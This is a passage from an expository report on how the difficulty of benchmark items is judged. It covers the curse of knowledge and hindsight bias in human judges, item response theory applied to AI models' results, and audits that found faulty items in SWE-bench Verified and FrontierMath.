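Trading reduced the bias more than feedback did. Camerer and colleagues had two groups of nine informed students buy and sell assets that paid out the earlier, uninformed group's average prediction, so a trader who overpaid because of hindsight lost money. After trading, these students' guesses showed about half as much bias as those of students working alone, although the difference was significant for only three of the eight companies. The researchers think the less biased traders moved prices in the right direction by trading more often. That would require traders to know roughly how biased they were compared with others, and they did. When they predicted their accuracy ranks after the experiment, the correlations with their true ranks were 0.58 and 0.78, though by then they had had some chance to find out. Angoff judges who discuss their estimates lose nothing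 by being wrong, which may be one reason discussion makes them agree without making them more accurate.

### When the judgment is about difficulty

Estimating company earnings or the probability of a historical event is fairly different from judging how hard a test question is. Camerer and colleagues also cite research on medical cases, in which public discussions of the cases led doctors to think the diseases had been easier to diagnose than they were. In other experiments, people directly predicted how well someone else would do at a task.

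The most famous example is in Elizabeth Newton's 1990 Stanford dissertation, *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions*. Newton had people tap the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but listeners recognised only about 3%. A tapper hears the tune and the words in their head, while the listener hears only knocks. The tappers' error of level was almost 50 percentage points, far larger than Fischhoff's, but the task is extreme because the listener lacks nearly everything that makes a song recognisable. Few test questions are like that, so the figure is a poor guide to how far off a designer will typically be.

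Kelley and Jacoby (1996), in *Adult Egocentrism*, used anagrams to study how people judge what others will find hard. Some participants had to solve each anagram before rating its difficulty for other people, while others saw the solution next to it. Those who solved the anagrams could judge by how long they took, which was a fairly good guide to which ones other people found hard. Those who saw the solutions relied on general ideas about what makes an anagram difficult, and their ratings were less accurate. But solving time misled participants when they had read the solution words earlier in the session. They solved those anagrams faster and then rated them as easier for everyone, although other people hadn't seen the words beforehand.

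In Pamela Hinds's *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), experts, intermediate users and novices predicted how long beginners would need for a task on a mobile phone. The experts underestimated the time most and made the least accurate predictions. Experts might differ from other people in more than their knowledge, so in a second study Hinds set the level of expertise herself. The more expert participants again made worse predictions.

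Hinds also tried to correct the predictions, for example by having people recall how long the task had once taken them or by alerting them to possible problems, but the experts resisted these corrections. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, cite studies in which explicit warnings about the bias, instructions to focus on the other person's perspective, and, in accounting decisions, rewards and penalties all failed to reduce it. An instruction in a benchmark's guidelines to "remember that solvers won't know the answer" would probably do very little.

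### What makes the answer hard to set aside

One explanation is that people start from their own knowledge and adjust too little. Fischhoff describes how this could work in hindsight. A person who knows that something happened starts at 100% and looks for reasons to lower that estimate, but stops too early. Likewise, a designer who can solve a problem might start by assuming that a competent solver will get it, then subtract something for the difficulties that come to mind. Fischhoff's results fit this explanation in that students' guesses about other students' answers were close to the answers students gave for themselves, so they seem to have used themselves as the model.

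Fischhoff preferred another account of his results, in which people fit the outcome into everything else they know about the event so quickly that they don't notice it happening. Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies in Camerer and colleagues' study, shows how this might happen. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report that students read mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 earnings by about 30 cents and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Somebody who knows about the $3.66 sees the 30 cents as the obvious clue, while somebody who doesn't sees one remark in a page of figures. The decisive detail in a puzzle probably looks obvious to the puzzle's author for the same reason. Fischhoff also suggests that people may reason backwards from the outcome to the situation before it. He compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where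 somebody who starts at the entrance would get lost.

People also mistake their own fluency with a task for the task being easy, as they did with the anagrams whose solutions they had recently read. This can happen even without knowing the answer. Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017), in *A "Curse of Knowledge" in the Absence of Knowledge?*, showed students some questions without the answers. Later, these students gave higher estimates of how many of their peers would know the answers than students seeing the questions for the first time. A designer who has reread an item twenty times while polishing the wording is likely to find it clearer than a solver will.

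Finally, practised people stop noticing steps that have become automatic, so they don't count those steps when judging how hard a task is. This would explain why Hinds's experts did worse than people who had learned the task less thoroughly.

These accounts can all be true at once, but they imply different remedies. If people merely adjust too little, telling them to adjust more should help, but the evidence is that it mostly doesn't. If they can no longer tell what the task is like without the answer, the better remedy is to ask someone who hasn't seen the solution, such as a colleague, to attempt the item.

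### Equations and story problems

Algebra teaching provides the best-known case of automatic steps misleading experts. A waiter works for six hours, makes $66 in tips and goes home with $81.90. What is his hourly wage? The same problem can be written as

6x + 66 = 81.90,

and the answer to both is 2.65. A beginner could meet either version in an exam, and a teacher might want to know which one more pupils will get wrong.

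Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs about the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, asked mathematics teachers and education researchers to rank problems like these by difficulty. The teachers and researchers tended to expect story problems to be harder than equations. A sensible argument for this view is that a story problem adds a step, because a pupil has to translate the story into an equation before solving it.

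The pupils' results were the opposite. In Koedinger and Nathan's *The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (2004), pupils who were learning algebra solved roughly two-thirds of the story problems and a little over 40% of the matching equations. Many of them never translated the story into an equation. They subtracted the tips from the total and divided the rest by six, or tried different wages until one fitted. The equations were harder because pupils were still learning to read algebraic notation. Their teachers had been fluent in it for so long that reading an equation no longer seemed to require any skill.

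This error puts tasks in the wrong order of difficulty, which is a serious problem for anyone choosing items for the easy part of a test. It was also worse among teachers with more expertise. In a companion study of 105 teachers, *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, high school teachers made the poorest predictions and middle school teachers the best, although the high school teachers generally had more training in mathematics. Nathan and Koedinger called this an expert blind spot. In *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers*, Nathan and Petrosino (2003) found the same pattern among people training to teach. Those who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems.

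Textbooks are another possible cause, besides expertise. They commonly introduce equations first and put story problems at the end of the chapter, and the teachers' rankings closely matched that order. Teachers could have absorbed it, and people who study more mathematics also spend more time with textbooks. The teachers' ranking is right for some problems, however. Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan (2008), in *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations*, found that equations were easier than story problems when the problems were more complex, with the unknown appearing twice. Working backwards from the total doesn't get a pupil very far with those. Which form is harder thus depends on the methods the solver has available, and the teachers' mistake was to assume that beginners would use the same method as they did.

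### Errors of order from learning the answers

Most research on the curse of knowledge measures only whether people's estimates are too high on average. Tullis and Feder also tested whether people's estimates rank questions in the right order of difficulty. They gave 131 students 40 trivia questions, whose solve rates among 100 comparable students ranged from 2% to 89%. Each participant answered a question, saw the correct answer, and then estimated what percentage of other participants would know it without having studied it. They went through the list three times, and by the last round had learned most of the answers.

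Participants' estimates of difficulty got worse between the first round and the third. The average estimate moved further from the true solve rate, and the correlation between estimated and true difficulty fell. These changes were modest, at 0.28 standard deviations for the average and 0.34 for the correlation. But the questions and the other participants had not changed, so learning the answers (or simply going through the questions repeatedly) had made people worse at telling hard questions from easy ones.

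Tullis and Feder think this happened because learning the answers removed information about difficulty, not because people relied too much on their own knowledge. In the first round, students could notice whether they knew an answer and how long it took to come to mind, and both helped predict how many others would know it. By the third round they answered nearly everything quickly, so these signs no longer distinguished hard questions from easy ones. The participants gave their own experience too much weight at first, but as they learned, they reduced that weight by more than its usefulness had fallen. When the researchers made people rely on it less in a later experiment, the estimates didn't improve. On this view, correcting the estimates afterwards can't recover the lost information.

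That fits the Groningen professors better than the usual description of the curse of knowledge does. They showed no general tendency to underestimate how hard the questions were, but they misjudged which questions were harder than others. Their study would be worth repeating with professors who had to answer every question before seeing the key. Margolis and colleagues found that medical judges gave lower estimates for questions they had answered wrong themselves, which suggests that people do take their own mistakes into account when they know about them.

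### How large the effect is

Some of the original findings have been hard to repeat. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's public record of replications, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's paper and counts two as failures, including one from 2025. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people answer as if they didn't know the outcome. These mixed results are a reason to distrust the specific figure of about 10 points, but they give little reason to doubt that the bias exists, since experiments with company earnings, anagrams and trivia questions also found evidence of it.

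The doubts are stronger for a related claim about everyday reasoning. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Birch and Bloom told students a story in which Denise moves her sister Vicki's violin while Vicki is away. Students who knew where the violin had gone were more likely to think that Vicki would look there first, especially if it was a plausible place for her to look. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven experiments with large samples. They couldn't reliably reproduce the finding, and estimated that the true effect was less than half as large as the original. They also suggested that plausibility matters too little for us to learn much about real life from the result. However, readers can easily work out what Vicki doesn't know, because the story states it. A benchmark designer has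 the harder task of working out what an unfamiliar solver will fail to think of, so the effect may not be as small there.

Practice may help in some settings. In *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2025) discuss evidence that the interference fades as people practise taking different viewpoints. In one of the tasks, participants follow instructions from an on-screen figure who can't see all the objects they can. But it is much easier to check what another person can see than what they would find difficult. Bejar's raters practised judging grammar questions over many sessions and never became accurate.

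The bias also depends on how surprising the answer is. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an outcome had occurred raised their estimates of its likelihood most when people who hadn't been told thought it unlikely. If the same is true of test items, designers should underestimate difficulty most when the answer is surprising. That would be unfortunate, because designers who want a hard item will often look for a surprising answer.

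### When the test-taker is an AI model

All of these experiments concern people who know less than the judge, but an AI model may know less than the benchmark designer about one item and far more about the next.

The ordinary curse of knowledge still applies wherever the designer knows something the model doesn't, such as where the trap is, which file matters or what format the scoring program expects. In Bercovich's example, an agent did the work and then failed over a dollar sign. That could easily happen when the designer thinks the required format is too obvious to mention. In these cases designers will probably overestimate how often models succeed.

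Designers who judge by their own experience can also overestimate a task's difficulty, because a model may have learned things that they haven't, or that they remember as hard to learn. Somebody who spent a month mastering an obscure programming library will tend to rate a question about it as difficult, but a model may have read all of the documentation in training. Models did reach high scores on many benchmarks sooner than the designers expected.

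Camerer and colleagues' formula can describe both mistakes, although they didn't intend it for this. Here K is the designer's own chance of solving an item, U is the model's true solve rate, and w is, say, 0.5.

| Item | Designer's own chance | Model's true solve rate | Designer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle in the designer's specialty | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A question from an unfamiliar field | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
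| Mean | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A designer who judges difficulty while knowing the answers can predict the average solve rate of two items exactly and still rank them in the wrong order. Human beginners find nearly everything harder than the designer does, so for them this habit would mostly make the predicted solve rates too high. For models it can produce a wrong ordering, which rescaling the predictions can't correct.

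Steps that people do automatically may cause even more misjudgments about models than about pupils. For example, people found the image questions in *An Exam for Active Observers* easy, but GPT-5.5 failed most of them. Counting the regions in a drawing takes most adults so little effort that they have no sense of what makes it difficult. A teacher was once a beginner and can ask a pupil who still is one. Designers have never learned to see the way a model does, so they have no earlier experience to recall, and it isn't clear who could serve as the equivalent of Hinds's intermediate users.

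People seem to assume that models find hard what people find hard. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux call this projection and test it in laboratory experiments and with real users. They found that people treat a model's failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence that it will do badly in general, and its success on a task humans find hard as strong evidence that it will do well.

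When people take a test, failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose that 95% of strong pupils and 40% of weak pupils can answer an easy question, while 30% of strong pupils and 5% of weak pupils can answer a hard one. Weak pupils are then 12 times as likely as strong pupils to fail the easy question (60% against 5%), but only about 1.4 times as likely to fail the hard one (95% against 70%). If a model's failures have little to do with what people find difficult, however, failing the easy question is no better evidence about its general ability than failing the hard one. Someone who judges models as they would judge people will dismiss a capable model because it miscounted some letters, or trust a weak one because it produced an impressive proof.

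In the field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux studied potential users of an AI system that gives parents advice. Some of its answers were unhelpful but resembled what a person might have expected to hear. Others were equally uninformative but less like a human answer, and these reduced people's trust considerably more and made them less likely to use the system later. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that making an AI system seem more human could backfire, since it encourages people to judge it by human standards.

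Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan's *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* tested how people revise their expectations of a model after seeing one of its answers. The researchers collected about 19,000 of these judgments across 79 tasks and found them regular enough that a language model trained on some could predict others. They then worked out which questions people would choose to hand over to various models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people gave them. People who see a model answer difficult questions well trust it with questions that look easier, including some that it gets wrong.

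Both sets of experiments collected beliefs about models, so they are more direct evidence than studies of pupils or traders. But the participants weren't benchmark designers, who have usually seen models fail in strange ways and may be less likely to assume that models find the same tasks hard as people do. The models are also old now. Newer ones make fewer of the mistakes that surprised people in 2024, so that assumption would lead to fewer wrong predictions about them, but better models give people no reason to stop making it.

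Projection and the curse of knowledge call for different precautions. A designer can reduce the curse by having colleagues attempt each item without the answer and recording how many succeed. This gives a better estimate of how hard the item is for people, but it doesn't help when a model finds different things hard. It could make matters worse if the designer becomes more confident in a human solve rate that has little to do with the model. For example, the experts' difficulty levels for the Putnam problems were right about people but didn't predict the models' accuracy.

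## How task difficulty is estimated from models' results

Once AI models have attempted a benchmark, the obvious measure of an item's difficulty is the share of models that failed it. But that share depends on which models attempted the item, and it doesn't show whether the strong models or the weak ones got the item right. Item response theory addresses both problems. Psychologists and exam boards developed it for testing people, and researchers now apply it to AI models.

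The data form a response matrix, a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. In this small example, 1 means a correct answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
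| Failure rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

Items 4 and 5 have the same failure rate. But the two models with the highest totals solved item 4, while only D and E, which did worst on the other four items, solved item 5. This suggests that something may be wrong with item 5, while item 4 looks like an ordinary hard item.

### Putting models and items on one scale

Item response theory gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty, and a formula turns the gap between them into a chance of success. The simplest version is the one-parameter formula, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

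P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73. Its chance is 1/(1 + exp(1)), or 27%, on an item of difficulty 2, and 50% on an item of difficulty 1. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving it. The Bradley–Terry model for comparing two questions has the same form, with a second question in place of the test-taker.

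Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the result. If 10 is added to every ability and every difficulty, the first model has ability 11 and faces an item of difficulty 10, but its chance is still 73%. No set of results could show which version is right, so researchers have to choose where zero lies. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, pulled the average ability of their 114 models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A difficulty of 1.5 on such a scale is relative to those models, and the same item would get a lower number from a stronger group. Numbers from two studies are comparable only if the studies share some models or items.

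Anyone who ranks models by their total score is implicitly relying on the Rasch formula. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proof. If the total score contains everything the results can reveal about ability, then when a model solves exactly one of two items, it must not matter which one. This requires the odds of solving one item to be a fixed multiple of the odds of solving the other, for weak and strong models alike, and only the Rasch formula has this property.

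### When different models attempted different items

The method is most useful when not every model has attempted every item. Suppose a group of strong models solved item X in 73% of attempts, while a group of weak models solved item Y in 50%. Y is the harder item if judged by failure rate (50% against 27%).

Now suppose both groups also attempted some shared items of equal difficulty, which the strong models solved 73% of the time and the weak ones 27%. In the Rasch formula, the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals ability minus difficulty. On the shared items, this logarithm is 1 for the strong models and −1 for the weak ones, so the groups' abilities are 2 apart. If the shared items' difficulty is set to 0, the abilities are 1 and −1. Item X must then have a difficulty of 0 and item Y a difficulty of −1, so Y is easier. The strong models would solve Y about 88% of the time.

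Statistical equating in the British physicians' exam works in much the same way. AI researchers need something similar because running agents is expensive and developers often don't test new models on old benchmarks. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fit a matrix with gaps by leaving the empty cells out of the calculation. This can't help if the groups have no items or models in common. It can also mislead if the gaps aren't accidental, for example because developers publish results mainly for the items their models solved.

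### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch formula assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter formula drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination as well:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A model of ability 1 has an 88% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0 if the item's discrimination is 2, but only a 52% chance if it is 0.1. At a discrimination of 0.1, even a model of ability 3 would have just a 57% chance, so results on the item are almost useless for telling which model is better.

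Items that differ in discrimination may not have a single order from easy to hard. An example is a pair of items in which P has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, and Q has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.5.

| Model's ability | Chance on item P | Chance on item Q |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 32% |
| 2 | 98% | 68% |

Item P is harder than item Q for weak models but easier for strong ones. A designer could rank such items correctly for this year's models, and the same ranking could be wrong for next year's.

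For multiple-choice questions, a three-parameter formula adds a guessing level below which the chance can't fall:

P(correct) = guessing + (1 − guessing) × (the two-parameter chance)

With four answer options, the guessing level might be 0.25. A model of ability 1 then has a 45% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 2 and discrimination 1, compared with 27% if the guessing level were zero. Land and Bikel also use a fourth parameter, a ceiling on the chance of success, which is useful for finding wrong answer keys.

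### How the numbers are found

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer program searches for the values that make the full set of observed results most probable. If a model of ability 1 solved one item and failed another, and their difficulties are 0 and 2, the probability of this result is 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. If the difficulties are swapped, it is 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.07, so the first pair fits far better. Qu and colleagues' program adjusts the items' values while holding the abilities fixed, then adjusts the abilities while holding the items' values fixed, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

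This search can fail when every model passes an item, because the fit keeps improving slightly as the program lowers the item's difficulty, so the program would never stop. Researchers therefore remove such items or limit the values. The search can also fail on large sets of results. When Qu and colleagues ran mirt, a standard program for exam data, on results from 2,211 models, it failed to reach a solution for four of six benchmarks. Their method worked on all six and was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative they tried.

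### From human volunteers to public response matrices

In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied the method to language processing, as far as they knew for the first time. About 1,000 people labelled each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other. The researchers used these responses to estimate how difficult each pair was for people, then used those difficulties to score language systems. Later researchers mostly used AI models as the test-takers, so their estimates measure difficulty for models.

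Public data have made difficulty much easier to estimate. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, from a lab at Stanford University, holds 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million items from 270 benchmarks. That averages only about 11 responses per item, and some benchmarks include answers from only one model, which is far too few to estimate difficulty.

The data for SWE-bench Verified are much better. This benchmark asks agents to fix real problems in open-source software by changing the code, and automated tests decide whether each fix works. AIMS has results for all 134 test-takers on all 500 items, 67,000 in total. It fitted the Rasch formula to 80% of them and predicted the rest. The AUC (on which guessing scores 0.5) was 0.941 on the results held back and 0.946 on those used for fitting, so the formula predicted new results almost as well as the ones it was fitted to.

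Krsteski and Meyer showed, though, that knowing which agents are strong is enough to get a fairly high AUC. The score was also measured on tasks that other agents had already attempted. Predicting the difficulty of a new task before anyone has run it is a separate and harder problem.

### What can distort the estimates

The formulas treat test-takers as independent, but AI models often aren't. If ten models share a base model, a gap in its training data may make all ten fail the same item, and the fit will count this as ten separate signs that the item is hard. Truong and colleagues point out that human exams usually have thousands of candidates, whereas many AI benchmarks have results from fewer than 100 models, many of them similar. For finding faulty items, they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Land and Bikel excluded models whose right and wrong answers correlated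 at 0.8 or more with another model's, but still warn that their 114 models amount to fewer than 114 independent test-takers.

Some benchmarks use a much narrower set of models. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests whether models can find bugs in software, bases its difficulty values on the results of three models, all made by Anthropic. Its designers plan to recalculate the values with a wider group of models.

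In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), estimates of item difficulty and discrimination stayed relatively stable when one developer's models were left out. The check used 122 models and 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro. The result suggests that the estimates don't depend heavily on the peculiarities of any one company's models, but the check can't detect the effect of traits that all the companies' models share.

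A single ability score may also be too little to describe a model. If one model has more ability than another, these formulas give it the better chance on every item. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, however, each of the two leading models was far ahead of the other on several tasks. Land and Bikel found milder specialisation in reward models, which developers train to judge the quality of other models' answers. These models did better than expected from their general ability on questions about which answer people would prefer, and worse on factual and mathematical ones. Researchers can estimate several abilities for each model, but then the order of difficulty depends on each model's strengths, and estimating it takes more data.

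Items that are far too easy or far too hard for the models provide little information. In the Rasch formula, the information one attempt gives about an item's difficulty is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when P is 50% but about 0.01 when P is 99%, so 100 attempts with a 99% chance of success provide about as much information as four with a 50% chance. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of their 20,986 items because all the models except the reward models gave the same answer, which was usually the correct one.

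The items that no model solves are a greater problem for anyone interested in dangerous capabilities. In 13 of the 77 challenges in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, no tested model found a bug, although each challenge contained a confirmed vulnerability. These 13 were evidently too hard for those models in that setting, but the results can't show whether a slightly better model would solve them or whether no model will for years.

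Translating an item can change how difficult it is. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and estimated the difficulties separately for each language. The rank correlation between two languages' difficulties averaged 0.50, but it was 0.72 for German and Russian and 0.19 for French and Telugu. The average correlation for discrimination was only about 0.10.

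Random error doesn't explain this, because different halves of the group of models gave similar estimates within each language. Some problems kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved by around 90 places. A designer who knew exactly how hard each problem was for these models in French would have known little about the order of difficulty in Telugu. Dhar and colleagues studied only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent across languages.

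### Faulty items that look hard

A wrong answer key can make an easy question look extremely hard. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is C, but the key says B. A model that knows the subject answers C and is marked wrong. A model that guesses at random passes a quarter of the time, and one that makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key passes every time. The failure rate is high, as it would be for a hard question, but weaker models pass more often than stronger ones.

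Item 5 in the small matrix shows this pattern. A simple way to detect it is to correlate the results on an item with the models' scores on all the other items. The correlation is 0.41 for item 4 and −0.91 for item 5. Item 4's correlation rises to 0.61 if item 5 is left out of the scores, because item 5 had inflated the scores of D and E. Many fitting programs don't allow a negative discrimination, so they give such an item a discrimination near zero or a very high difficulty. A researcher who looks only at the fitted difficulty could easily mistake the item for one of the best in the benchmark.

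Truong and colleagues used the Rasch formula to search for faulty benchmark items. Under the formula, models that solve one item should be more likely to solve any other, so negative correlations between items are suspicious. They asked experts to check the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of these items were flawed.

One flawed item asked how much Peter paid for 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The scoring program accepted $7 but rejected $7.00, so models were marked wrong for using the same format as the prices in the question. In an exam from Thailand, scanning software had apparently misread the Thai numeral seven as three, which removed the correct option.

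A slang-filled prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asked for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (slang for a woman) who runs a technology company. It tested whether the model would write a negative stereotype of a woman. Models that missed the slang wrote about an actual bird and did better. A safety evaluator could mistake this failure to understand the prompt for good behaviour.

Land and Bikel use the ceiling on the chance of success to find wrong answer keys. They fit each item twice, once assuming that a model of unlimited ability would always agree with the key and once assuming that it never would. If the second fit explains the results better, the key is probably wrong. This method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, excluding questions with no single right answer, 95% had wrong keys. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgments, and it is a strong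 model itself, so the check isn't fully independent of a method that looks for strong models disagreeing with the key. The method also needs many models. The share of real errors among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

Some good items show the same pattern. If a question has a tempting wrong answer, weak models may guess at random while stronger ones all choose that answer. Land and Bikel warn that the results alone can't distinguish such an item from one with a wrong answer key, so they treat a flag as a reason to review the item.

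### The SWE-bench Verified audits

If a test rejects every correct solution, all the models fail and their results show no suspicious pattern, so somebody has to read the task to find the fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which engineers did this. Engineers had already checked the benchmark's tasks in 2024, when they reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, three engineers to each task, and OpenAI kept 500. For the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts.

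They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to improve pylint, a program that checks Python code, but the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The tests for one task on a mathematics library covered three separate problems, but the description covered only one.

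The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard and amounts to about 82 of the 500, but a ranking by failure rate would place those same tasks among the most difficult. As models improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of the failures. If 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible, they account for a tenth of the failures when models fail 250 tasks and half when models fail 50. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and someone looking at the scores alone might have concluded that the remaining tasks were especially hard.

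Some models passed the faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the software in question, had added this setting around version 4.1, so its training data evidently included information about the real fix. If stronger models tend to have memorized more of these fixes, a faulty task can have clearly positive discrimination, and none of the statistical checks would flag it. The Rasch formula's excellent fit to SWE-bench Verified doesn't rule this out, because the formula predicts whether an agent passes the tests, whatever the reason.

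Leaked items, which models may have seen in training, can also look easier than they are. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, found that these items tended to have lower fitted difficulties and badly written items higher ones. Neither tendency held for every benchmark.

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead, and later withdrew the advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review flagged 200 of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Yet the best models passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so if that estimate is right, they passed at least a third of the broken ones. One explanation is that some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete solutions, which makes a task look easier than it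 is. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many at research level, written and checked by expert mathematicians. In 2026, its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, began an AI-assisted review of the problems. In May, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them.

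According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The most difficult tier had errors in 19 of 50 problems (38%), compared with 128 of 300 (43%) in the other tiers. Before the update, a model that solved every problem correctly could have been marked wrong on up to 42% of them.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed similar. In other cases, correcting faulty items can change the ranking substantially. Truong and colleagues describe a revision of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place, although only about 5% of the items were invalid. Most of the models tested got nearly everything right, so a few bad items could decide their order.

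Estimates of how hard individual FrontierMath problems are for models, and comparisons of those estimates with what the mathematicians expected, need to be redone wherever the benchmark's reference answer changed. Before June 2026, the results appeared to confirm the mathematicians' view that the problems were extremely hard for AI, partly because correct answers were being marked wrong.

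## Where human and model difficulty agree and where they separate

Researchers can estimate difficulty from models' own results and then check whether models fail the questions people find hard. The published correlations between human and model difficulty are mostly positive and mostly low. People and models clearly struggle with different things on some questions, but a correlation can also be low because human difficulty is recorded only as a rough label, or because the questions are too alike.

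### Thousands of models on six benchmarks

The largest comparison is *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which Kordi, Nayak and colleagues published in November 2025. They collected results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran openly available models on fixed benchmarks, and fitted the Rasch formula to each benchmark separately.

| Benchmark | Content | Items | Models |
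|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| BBH | Reasoning tasks that earlier language models found hard | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| MuSR | Questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | 4,433 |

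The order of difficulty is very stable with this many models. When the researchers used a random quarter of the models, the order had a rank correlation of at least 0.998 with the order from all the models.

They compared this order with several human-based measures, such as a question's school grade or level of study, the number of steps in its solution, and the length of the question and answer. For ARC, earlier researchers had also added expert ratings of easy, medium or hard, and two scales for the kind of thinking a question requires, starting with simple recall.

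Most of the correlations, including those for expert ratings and school grade, were between −0.3 and 0.3. The paper reports a separate correlation for each measure, and some of the measures come from two smaller benchmarks: IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and GPQA-Extended, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Measure | Benchmark | Rank correlation with model difficulty |
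|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Solution steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
| Solution steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | IFEval | −0.14 |
| Answer length | GPQA-Extended | −0.17 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The highest figure, 0.56 for answer length in MATH, is uncertain. It appears in the main text, but an appendix caption lists only the GSM8K and BBH figures as moderately positive and describes the correlations for answer length as consistently negative.

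The number of solution steps predicted model difficulty fairly well in GSM8K and not at all in MATH. A likely reason is that GSM8K problems are chains of simple arithmetic, so each step adds another chance of an error. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would solve 90% of two-step problems but only 66% of eight-step ones. MATH problems come from competitions and are often hard because the solver has to find an idea, after which the solution may be short. For example, one MATH problem is to find the average number of cards between two jokers shuffled into a 52-card deck. Each card is equally likely to be above both jokers, between them or below them, so the answer is 52/3. The solution takes three sentences, but the problem was in the second-hardest tenth for models.

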